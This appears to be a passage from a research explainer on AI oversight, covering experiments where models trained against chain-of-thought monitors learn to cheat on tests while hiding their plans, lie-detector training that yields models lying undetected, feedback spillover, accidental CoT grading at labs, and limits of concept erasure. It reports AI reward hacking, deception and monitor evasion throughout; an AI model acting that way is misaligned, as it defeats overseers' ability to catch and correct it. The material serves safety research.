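Early in training, the penalised version produced more genuine solutions than the baseline with rejection sampling, and its accepted solutions contained no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of accepted cheating began to climb quickly, while the baseline's stayed low. Rejection sampling made almost no difference to the penalised version, which had already learned to avoid the monitor's flags.

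The drawback of the baseline's low rate was that, by the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of its attempts, which used a lot of computation and left the task unsolved. But developers can at least see from this failure that something has gone wrong with the model.

If developers could identify the turning point, they could stop training just before it and keep the gains. The monitor's output doesn't reveal that point, but Baker and colleagues could identify it by restoring the original tests. They doubt that developers will have such a check as tasks become more varied and cheating more complex.

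Both methods favour solutions that pass the tests and the monitor, but they can leave different amounts of cheating. Suppose a model produces 100 solutions that pass the tests, 20 genuine and 80 cheating. The monitor flags 76 of the cheating solutions and none of the genuine ones. Rejection sampling keeps the 20 genuine solutions and the 4 cheating ones that the monitor missed, so one in six accepted solutions is a cheat.

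Reinforcement learning starts by rewarding the same 24 solutions, but this changes the model, so the next round has a different mixture of solutions. Baker and colleagues write that the proportions of the remaining good and bad behaviour can vary, depending on which is easier to learn and earns more reward. If the tasks are hard, the 20 genuine solutions might have taken 100 honest attempts, while every unflagged cheat earned its reward on the first try. Unflagged cheating then earns five times as much reward per attempt as honest work, and training can make it common even though it started out rare. If honest attempts nearly always succeeded, cheating would lose this advantage, and training would favour honesty because there are more genuine solutions to reward.

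This explanation fits the timing of the results. At first, the model wrote out a plan for most of its cheating, so the penalty mainly discouraged cheating. Once the model cheated often enough without writing a plan, training could reinforce that behaviour instead. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, for example by making the tasks easier.

### Levy's objection

Josh Levy argued in a comment on the work that its design made evasion the easiest option. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains his objection that the model could keep altering tests and had to change only what it wrote beforehand. If the monitor had also read its actions, the model would have had to disguise the cheating in both places, and solving the task honestly might have been easier.

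Baker and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's actions from the monitor to study the effect of training pressure on the chain of thought alone. They acknowledge that giving the monitor the full transcript, as they had in the real training run, would be more natural. They say the model could get away with such simple cheating only because the monitor did not read its actions.

Levy is probably right about this kind of cheating, since a change to a test is easy to spot in a record of the model's actions, but other kinds are less obvious. In the real training run, GPT-4o missed 40% of the two common hacks when it read only the actions and outputs. Adding the reasoning raised its true positive rate from 60% to 95%. If training against the full transcript had taught the model to leave its plans out of its reasoning, the monitor would have had little more than the actions to read, and its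 true positive rate might have fallen back towards 60%. Whether honest work would then have been easier than cheating would have depended on how many of the missed hacks the model could still find.

Kaufmann and colleagues offer a more general way to predict when training on reasoning will do harm. Their summary, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, divides the reward into one part for the final output and another for the chain of thought, which may be aligned, unrelated or in conflict. They predicted that only conflicting rewards would make a model harder to monitor, and their experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards had this effect. Models also had difficulty learning to satisfy both parts of a conflicting reward.

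The rewards in the OpenAI experiment appear to conflict, because one part rewards passing the tests by any means and the other penalises the reasoning that leads to the easiest way of passing them. A reward for writing clearly might not conflict with the task. So the harm comes from penalising reasoning that helps a model earn its other rewards, rather than from training on the chain of thought in general.

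### Penalising only the answer

Baker and colleagues conclude that it may be safest to leave the chain of thought out of the reward and keep it for monitoring. Developers might then have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models, which the researchers call a *monitorability tax*. But training that never scores the reasoning can still change it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows that penalising something in a model's final answer can also make it disappear from the reasoning. The paper calls this *feedback spillover* and identifies two causes.

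Let z be the reasoning and y the answer that follows it. T is the reward for the task, and P is a penalty calculated only from the answer, so it is zero or negative. In its basic form, a reinforcement learning update moves the model's parameters in the direction

(T + P) · ∇log p(z) + (T + P) · ∇log p(y | z)

The first gradient, ∇log p(z), is the direction that makes the reasoning more likely. The second is the direction that makes the answer more likely, given that reasoning. P multiplies both gradients, although P depends only on the answer.

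One cause of spillover is the P in the first term. Innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and such an answer avoids the penalty, so training reinforces the reasoning as well. The other cause is that the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer. Even if P appeared only in the second term, learning to leave something out of answers could generalise to leaving it out of the reasoning.

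The paper tests a remedy for each cause. *Reward targeting* removes P from the first term, so the penalty no longer affects which reasoning training reinforces. *Mind and face* uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the two no longer share parameters. The researchers tried both remedies on three tasks, using Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and averaging the results over ten runs. They measured the reasoning with the same check they applied to the answer, but did not include that measurement in the reward.

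| Task | What the penalty discouraged in the answer | What happened to the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle whose answer is stored in the file that checks it | Mentioning that file | It mentioned the file less often, though the model still nearly always gave the right answer | No spillover, and a high reward |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the derivative in expanded form | The expanded form disappeared | Most of the expanded form returned, with the same reward |
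| Answer a question with a hint in the prompt | Mentioning the hint | It mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | The hint appeared about as often as without a penalty, but the reward was close to zero |

The puzzle and the hinted question are clear cases of evasion. The researchers chose the right answers at random, so a model could reliably give them only by looking in the file or using the hint. A model that kept giving right answers but mentioned the file or hint less often was still using it, which is what the check was meant to reveal.

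In the polynomial result, by contrast, the penalised behaviour was gone. The model had stopped writing the expanded derivative that the check was meant to detect, and it could still solve the problem by another method that didn't need it. The result shows that a penalty on answers can change how a model reasons, but it isn't evidence of evasion.

The remedies were also less successful than the paper's abstract suggests. They improved both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training on only two of the three tasks. On the third task, the hinted questions, each remedy used alone kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward.

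In all three tasks, the model could succeed without the text that disappeared. The results therefore do not rule out that a model would keep writing out reasoning it needs, even if training penalised related material in its answers.

Baker and colleagues list other indirect pressures on reasoning. If developers fix only the loopholes that a monitor flags, the others remain, and training can gradually reinforce cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning. A penalty for long reasoning could lead the model to do more of the work in its activations. The researchers had not seen the first effect in their own training runs, and they expected such pressures to matter less than direct training against a monitor.

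### What developers do now

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, advise developers to hide a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that this is meant to stop models from learning to evade chain-of-thought monitors. The guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. A developer who followed both recommendations would penalise outputs without scoring the reasoning, the arrangement that produced spillover in the Qwen experiments.

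Companies have sometimes broken this rule by accident. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, says in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

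Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error, if the inspector knew to look for it. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one exposed chain of thought. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so finding the smaller error would have required a much larger or automated search.

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to search its past training runs and found that its graders had sometimes read the reasoning too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's recorded attempts at tasks. OpenAI argued that this had probably done little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the company's measure of how well the model could be monitored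 stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But an effect too small for these tests to detect could still matter. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalised it only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while remaining just as easy to monitor in every other way. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such worrying statements at roughly 3%.

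This possibility is hard to rule out because OpenAI does so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and all but one applied pressure to more samples than the accident did in any released model. The experiments did not substantially change the features of reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those features, but thought that rare admissions of bad intentions might change at a different speed.

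The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on these accidents. Spillover from training on outputs could plausibly have a larger effect, as could training new models on text from older models whose reasoning had already become less informative. A company could therefore hide the chain of thought from every grader and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability directly, during training and before it deploys a model.

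## When did training with a lie detector produce honest models?

Baker and colleagues tested one way of penalising reasoning, and their model learned to evade the monitor. Cundy and Gleave trained models with a lie detector under many settings. Some produced mostly honest models, and others produced models that lied undetected in nearly every answer. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, whether the model learned from its own answers, and how strongly training kept the model near its starting point.

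### From lie detector to training signal

Cundy and Gleave used GPT-4o and two other language models to generate about 65,000 scenarios for the experiment. In one, an entertainment app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. Each scenario includes a truthful answer, which in this case admits the incident, and a deceptive answer, which denies it.

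The researchers imagined a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers, like the phone shop's customers, miss lies and prefer them to the truth. Expensive reviewers recognise lies and reject them. To save money, the developer sends an answer to an expensive reviewer only if a lie detector flags it.

The detector was a probe that read the middle-layer activations of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of each answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the scenarios, kept another 5% for testing, and used the remaining 58,500 for training. They could choose how many lies the detector caught by moving its threshold. It caught most lies while flagging only 0.1% of truthful answers, but catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers.

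Simulated reviewers then chose one answer from each pair. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, and a standard formula turned the rewards into choices:

P(lie chosen) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

This gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth and a detected lie a 12% chance. (The original paper gives 5% for a detected lie, which doesn't match its formula.) A truthful answer kept its reward of 1 even if the detector flagged it, because the expensive reviewer would see that it was true. False alarms therefore cost the developer money but didn't discourage honesty.

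The detector had no other role in training. The model first learned to imitate the chosen answers, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty. Cundy and Gleave then compared further training with DPO, which learns directly from the fixed pairs, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes eight answers to each question. A separate *reward model*, trained to predict the reviewers' choices, scored these answers, and GRPO made the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO therefore trained the model against a learned imitation of the reviewers and their detector, not against the detector itself.

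The researchers measured honesty by having GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the facts in each scenario. GPT-4o didn't use the probe, and its judgments matched the researchers' own on 91 of 100 answers.

### Results by setting

| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
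| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The three trained models in the table each answered 100 test questions. GRPO with the better detector produced a model that lied less than the original, so training had removed some of the detected property. The model it produced with the weaker detector lied almost all the time.

With GRPO, the models went abruptly from mostly honest to mostly lying as the detector got worse. Detectors that caught more than 90% of lies led to mostly honest models. Once the true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of the models' answers were lies, and nearly all of those lies passed the detector at the threshold used for labelling. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

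The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a true positive rate near 70%, about 90% of GRPO models' answers were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05. At the lowest values of β, the answers also became less varied, until they all followed the same cautious template. Raising β drove lying towards zero. With a true positive rate near 90%, changing β made much less difference to GRPO and almost none to DPO, whose models lied in fewer than 10% of answers even with hardly any penalty.

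Many of the evasive lies from the model in the third row scored well above honest answers but below the labelling threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. It would have been less useful for the DPO model, because 85% of that model's answers were true and a lower threshold would have flagged many of those too.

### Why honesty won although lying paid more

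An undetected lie had the highest reward in every run, but a model could profit from this only by telling the right lies. If the detector catches a share t of the lies in the data, the average reward for a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average reward for lying without regard to the detector is less than the reward of 1 for a truthful answer whenever t is above one third. With the 57% detector, for example, it is 0.29. To earn more by lying than by answering truthfully, the model had to learn the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

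The reward model had to learn this difference from examples, and a good detector left few. To measure how well it learned, Cundy and Gleave trained a version of the reward model on the rewards themselves instead of the reviewers' choices. The number of undetected lies in this table is derived from the 58,500 training pairs.

| Lies caught by the detector | Undetected lies in the training data | Undetected lies the reward model recognised |
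|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23,400 | About 70% |
| 70% | 17,550 | About 55% |
| 88% | 7,020 | About 35% |
| Nearly 100% | Very few | Almost none |

If the reward model scores an undetected lie like any other lie, the model in training gains nothing by telling it. At high true positive rates, honesty therefore depended partly on the reward model failing to learn what the reviewers preferred. More data or a better reward model could remove this protection. Cundy and Gleave treat the version trained on the rewards themselves as a stand-in for a more powerful reward model, and it led to more lying at a given true positive rate. They report that GRPO began producing honest models at a true positive rate of about 75% with this version and about 60% with the ordinary one. But elsewhere they give 70 to 75% for the ordinary one, so the difference may be small.

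They doubt that the reward model explains everything. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the share of lies among the trained model's answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of answer common if it scores slightly better than the others. This may also have happened with the unflagged cheating in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

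DPO avoided this because it had little chance to explore. For each question, it trained on one truthful answer and one lie, neither of which the model had written. These pairs could teach it how often reviewers preferred lies overall, but not easily which features made a lie succeed. GRPO compared eight of the model's own answers to the same question, so it could reinforce lies that scored better than others. With an 82% detector, the simulated reviewers would choose the lie in about 23% of pairs. The DPO model's 15% is not far from that, as one would expect if it had learned the reviewers' general preference and little about the detector.

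The KL penalty worked in a third way, by keeping the GRPO model close to the reference model. Cundy and Gleave found that the reference model lied at much the same modest rate whichever detector they used, even though a weak detector put more lies among the answers the model was trained to copy. A model that lied in nearly every answer, in a style the detector missed, would therefore have been far from the reference model. The penalty would not protect against such lying if the reference model were already a skilled liar.

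### Evasion through the text alone

The researchers always scored a trained model's answer by feeding its text to the original model and applying the probe to the original's activations. Representing a lie differently in its own layers therefore couldn't help a trained model escape the detector; it had to write different words. A model could also evade a probe that reads its own activations during training by changing how it represents a lie, and the honest results in this experiment don't show that training would have prevented this.

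The probe responded largely to meaning, so rewording a lie was not always enough to evade it. In one test scenario, a virtual museum displays a company's invented environmental achievement, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified it independently. A direct yes had a lie score above 0.999, and so did the same lie in Russian and in rhyme. Three answers from a GRPO model trained with a weak detector scored much lower. One was still a direct lie and scored 0.12. Another called the claims part of a verified strategy, dismissed the need for independent checks, and scored 0.0006. The third admitted that nobody had verified the claims but presented them as the company's real goals, and it scored almost zero.

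The third answer is partly honest. Training with this detector made some answers more truthful but not fully truthful, so the measured rate of lying depends on how the judge treats half-truths. Cundy and Gleave required a direct contradiction to count an answer as a lie, so they could miss a misleading omission.

### A larger test in 2026

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven Llama and Qwen models with up to 405 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave are among the authors, so this is not an independent replication. Training with detectors that caught at least 90% of lies again produced mostly honest models, while weaker detectors produced more deceptive models. With the best detectors, undetected lies were also rarer in larger models.

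As the detector got worse, lying increased more gradually than it had in the original experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is mainly because they adjusted β during training to keep every model at about the same KL divergence from its reference model, and because they trained the reward model for half as long. They didn't test DPO, so the evidence for its advantage still comes only from the original experiment.

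Hollinsworth and colleagues found support for the explanation based on the reward model. They calculated how often the reward model ranked an undetected lie above an honest answer. Better detectors made this less common, and the more often it happened, the more undetected lies the trained model told. In most of their comparisons, the reference model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's ranking errors did. These are correlations across training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that something else, such as model size, could affect all of these quantities.

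They also used a stricter judge, which counted misleading omissions as lies. This table compares its results with those from the original judge's instructions on 200 answers from each version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a detector that caught about 70% of lies.

| Version of the model | Lies, original judge | Lies, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 23.5% | 30% |
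| Reference model | 39% | 47% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74% |

The judges disagreed about 33 answers from the fully trained model. A person who labelled these answers without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28. The earlier experiment may therefore have undercounted lies, especially in the models that had learned to evade. The reference model was also less honest here than Cundy and Gleave found. It lied more than the original model according to both judges, so the KL penalty kept the final model close to one that already lied in about two in five answers.

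Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes to the trained models to check whether reading the original model's activations had made their results look better than they were. The new probes missed about the same share of lies. But the researchers had fitted them using the same ready-made answers as the old ones, which included none of the lies that training had produced. A probe fitted to those lies might have caught more.

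The researchers again used the detector only to label data. They cite later work that made a deception probe part of the reward in reinforcement learning. In that work, models learned to evade the probe unless the KL penalty or the penalty for detected lies was strong enough. *The Deception Problem*, a research summary from FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave work, gives similar conditions for honesty: limiting how far the model can move from an honest original and penalising detected lies heavily.

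### What the simulated reviewers leave out

The first experiment used one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, which their developer had already trained to be honest. The follow-up trained models in a wider range of sizes, but on the same scenarios. In both, a formula took the place of human reviewers, and every choice was between a true answer and a lie. Real reviewers mostly compare answers that differ in other ways, such as how useful they are. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their data had no measure of usefulness, although a developer would want cheap reviewers in large part to judge it.

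Lies were also unusually common, at half of all answers. The expensive reviewers therefore checked so many answers that checking the same number at random would also have given honesty a higher average reward than lying. The researchers calculate that the detector has a clear advantage when lies are rarer. If one answer in ten is a lie and the detector needs only 300 training examples, checking the answers it flags still makes lying less rewarding than honesty, but checking the same number at random does not.

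Most of the expensive reviews may be unnecessary. In one variant of the method, every flagged answer receives a reward of −1 without review, even if it is true. With a detector that catches 80% of lies, this would save 48,600 reviews. Cundy and Gleave found that the variant worked about as well as the full method up to a true positive rate of 90%. At 95%, one model lied much more, and they suggested that the false alarms had given it information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw no such increase, even when the detector flagged about half of the truthful answers.

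They reached that level of false alarms by fitting the detector to data not used in training. Detectors fitted to other collections of true and false statements still produced fairly honest models, but flagged many more truthful answers. For the Qwen models, catching 90% of lies meant flagging more than 30% of truthful answers. A detector fitted to the ready-made answers also worked much less well on answers the models wrote themselves.

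The detector worked worst on lies that the models told without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually instructed the models to deceive, so that they could collect deceptive answers in the models' own words, and the detector separated these lies from the truth almost perfectly. Of the uninstructed lies, it flagged 9% from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle and some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

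Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90% on the kind of answers the detector will be used on. A detector can reach this rate on prepared lies and still miss most spontaneous ones. If it caught only 9% of lies, a model that ignored the detector and lied would earn an average of 1.73 under the experiment's rewards, compared with 1 for telling the truth.

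## How much must a detector see before evading it costs as much as removal?

Cundy and Gleave made their detector catch more lies by moving its threshold. A developer can also let a detector read more, or check the model with many detectors at once. A *class* of detectors is a set of functions with the same form, such as all linear probes on one layer, or all neural networks with up to a million parameters. A model defeats a class if no detector in it can do better than guessing whether the property is present. A model has fewer ways to defeat a larger class. The largest class contains every function of the activations, and a model can defeat it only if its activations contain no information about the property.

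### One direction in fifty

Suppose the activations behind the shop assistant's false answers differ from those behind its true answers by 1 unit in each of 50 perpendicular directions. The straight-line distance between them is √50, or about 7.1. If the detector reads only one of these directions, the optimiser can evade it with a move of length 1, leaving the other 49 differences in place. If the detector reads k directions and checks each one separately, the shortest move that evades it has length √k.

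| Directions the detector reads | Shortest move that passes | Remaining distance from the true answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the detector reads all 50 directions, so passing it and removing the property take the same move. A detector may not have to read all 50 for this to happen. Suppose the assistant can't produce false answers unless at least 20 of the differences are intact. Passing a detector that reads 31 directions means removing those 31 differences, which leaves only 19. The shortest move that passes, about 5.6 units, therefore also ends the false answers. Evasion takes as large a move as removal once the directions that the detector doesn't read are too few to sustain the property.

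A single probe could instead add all 50 directions into one score. If they are equally easy to change, the shortest way to lower this score by 50 is to move 1 unit along each, which is removal. But if one direction is 100 times as easy to change as the others, the change with the smallest penalty moves 33.6 units along that direction and only a third of a unit along each of the others. Its penalty is 8.4, compared with 24.5 for removal, and it leaves two thirds of the difference in the other 49 directions. To prevent this, the developer has to check the directions separately, which takes more than one probe.

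### Defeating every linear probe

Developers usually don't know which directions carry a property. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out what it takes to defeat all linear probes at once, whatever directions they read. They studied *concept erasure*, which edits a model's activations so that classifiers can no longer read a given concept from them. The edit changes the activations directly instead of through training, so its size is a rough guide to the minimum an optimiser would have to change.

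They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the activations have the same average for every value of the concept. In the shop, the average over false answers would have to equal the average over true ones. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activations. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, as the usual losses for fitting linear classifiers are, so the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average output. If both groups have the same average activations, the classifier can therefore do no better than give every answer the same output. If the averages differ, some linear probe can detect the difference.

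The LEACE edit turns the activations x into

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that lies along the differences between the group averages, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the group averages equal.

This edit changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply them by a matrix and add a constant. It is also the smallest such edit for every choice of the matrix M. When the phone maker used a single probe, M determined whether the assistant mainly changed its tone or its answers. When the phone maker uses all linear probes, the assistant can't change only its tone, whatever M is, because some probe would detect any remaining difference in the averages.

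With two groups, the averages differ along a single line, so the edit removes only one dimension. In the example with 50 directions, that dimension is the diagonal combining them all, and removing it closes the whole gap of 7.1. For 18 word classes, such as nouns and verbs, LEACE removed 17 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. An older method, INLP, repeatedly fits a classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify the word classes better than chance. Defeating probes one at a time can therefore change far more than necessary without defeating the whole class of probes.

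The edit can have little effect on performance at other tasks. Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's activations for short biographies so that linear classifiers could not detect gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

But removing a few dimensions can also do great damage. When the researchers erased word classes from every layer of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text. Predicting from only how common each word is gives a lower error, 2.66 bits. Erasing the same number of random directions raised the error only to 0.63. The damage depended on how much the model relied on the concept, not on how many dimensions were removed.

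### Four answers with the same average

The property can remain even when the averages are equal. Suppose two numbers describe each of the shop assistant's answers about swimming pools. The first is 1 if the phone is waterproof according to the specification sheet and −1 if it is not. The second is 1 if the assistant answers yes and −1 if it answers no. An answer is true when the two numbers match, so the true answers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

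If all four cases are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), and LEACE leaves every point where it is. Yet multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for each true answer and −1 for each false one, so a detector that can multiply separates the two groups perfectly.

A linear probe can also do better than the theorem might suggest. A threshold on the sum of the two numbers can separate the point (1, 1) from the rest, classifying three of the four points correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average of a convex loss, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC. Suppose a probe scores nine in ten false answers at 1 and the rest at −9, and nine in ten true answers at −1 and the rest at 9. Both groups average 0, but a random false answer scores higher than a random true one 81% of the time.

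An edit hides the difference from every possible function only if it makes the true and false points coincide. The smallest such edit moves each of the four points by 1, for example by setting the second number to 0. The activations then no longer show which answer the assistant gave. Allowing detectors to use multiplication therefore raises the necessary move from 0 to 1.

Becoming honest instead moves each false answer a distance of 2, for instance from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), and leaves no false answers to detect. Experiments on erasure measure how hard it is to remove information from activations, and changing a habit may be harder or easier.

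Belrose and colleagues suggest erasing a concept during training, so that the model has to learn without it. They leave open whether gradient descent would evade the erasure by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

### The measured price of removal

Preventing nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described this as largely an open problem. Two methods from 2026 come close, at least against the classifiers they were tested on. Both rely on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activations correlate with the concept. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the concept are independent, in which case no detector can beat guessing.

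Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information disappears as protection increases. In one experiment, they took the activations that a network called DeepMoji produced for tweets and gradually erased information about whether each tweet was in African-American or standard American English, which the dataset uses as a stand-in for race. At each stage, they fitted several nonlinear classifiers to recover race and recorded the best accuracy. They also measured how well a classifier could tell happy tweets from sad ones.

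This table shows accuracy on happy and sad tweets. Each column is a version of the dataset with a different share of happy tweets in African-American English, from 50% to 80%. The sad tweets have the opposite split, so race and sentiment are unrelated in the 50% column.

| Best accuracy at recovering race | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
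| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasing nearly all information about race reduced accuracy by less than 1 point when race and sentiment were unrelated, and by 14.6 points when they were most closely related. Akbari and colleagues think the drop was larger in the second case because a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the activations depend on race.

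Another possible reason is that, in the 80% column, activations that reveal sentiment well also reveal race. Suppose a sentiment classifier is right with probability a, whatever the race and sentiment. A guess at race based on its output would then be right with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). Keeping this at or below 55% requires a to be at most 58.3%, and the measured accuracy was 57.8%. But the same calculation would allow 75% accuracy in the row above, so it doesn't explain the loss there.

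*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) introduces a more efficient method. One network compresses the activations into a code, and another rebuilds them from the code and the concept's label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the code needs to carry everything except the concept. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the code and the concept.

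They tested the method on the same collection of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers recovered gender from BERT's activations more than 99% of the time and profession 80.5% of the time. A shorter training run reduced accuracy to 60.4% for gender and 76.3% for profession, and a longer one reduced it to 54.7% and 72.3%. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.7%. As gender accuracy fell by the first 39 points, profession accuracy fell by about 4, and it fell by another 4 as gender accuracy dropped the next 6.

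The measured loss of profession accuracy from erasing gender depends partly on the method. With gender accuracy at about 56%, Simai and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 74%. Akbari and colleagues' method kept it at about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. The measured losses are therefore upper limits, which better methods may reduce. The loss also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to erase gender from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they saw only a mild loss. They suggest that the loss reflects how a particular model has mixed the two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

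Simai and colleagues tested which information erasure removes, using artificial data that depended on three hidden quantities, only one of which was linked to the concept. Erasure left the other two almost intact, but it removed more information about the linked quantity when the link was stronger. Toxicity is similarly linked to topic. In their experiments on toxic prompts, a prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so any edit that pushes a toxicity detector below that level must also remove some information about the topic.

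Neither method guarantees complete removal in practice. Simai and colleagues prove that their code keeps everything except the concept if it allows perfect reconstruction and is exactly independent of the concept, but real training doesn't fully meet those conditions. When they tested two sets of tweets for remaining dependence on race, they found none in samples of 1,000 tweets, but in samples of 5,000 they found some in 10 of 20 cases for one set and 13 of 20 for the other. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers a guarantee, but only if the activations take a finite number of values and the developer knows their distribution.

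The measured protection also depends on the choice of classifier. When Akbari and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method, small neural networks did no better than chance, much like the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. A support vector machine, also a nonlinear classifier, reached about 80% on the same activations. After the researchers compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the original activations had contained the information, but the networks had struggled to learn to extract it.

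Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general solution exists. In the worst case, the activations could hold a concept in an encrypted form that no practical detector or editor could find. They conjecture that a developer cannot feasibly hide a concept from every nonlinear detector without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

### What a detector of fixed size can miss

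*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows how a detector's size limits what it can enforce. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The *generator* produces images, and the *discriminator* is trained to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is the detector, and the detected property is any difference between the generated images as a whole and the real ones.

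If no discriminator of a given size can tell the two apart, one might expect the generator to produce the full range of real images. Arora and colleagues prove that it may produce only a small part of that range. Suppose the generator has stored m real photographs, chosen at random, and simply returns one of them each time. If

m ≥ c · pΔ² log(LL_φp/ε) / ε²

then, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵖ, no discriminator with p parameters has an advantage of more than ε over guessing. Here c is a constant, Δ limits the size of the scores used in training, and L and L_φ limit how sharply the discriminator's output and those scores can change. Leaving out the constants and the logarithm, about p/ε² photographs are enough. Doubling the size of the discriminator doubles this number, and halving ε quadruples it.

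The proof works because discriminators with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same outputs, so only a limited number of discriminators of a given size differ substantially. With enough stored photographs, each of these discriminators gives about the same average output on them as on real images in general. Training the discriminator on more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

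For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million. If images varied in 40 independent yes-or-no features, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, and 100 million stored photographs would miss more than 99.99% of them.

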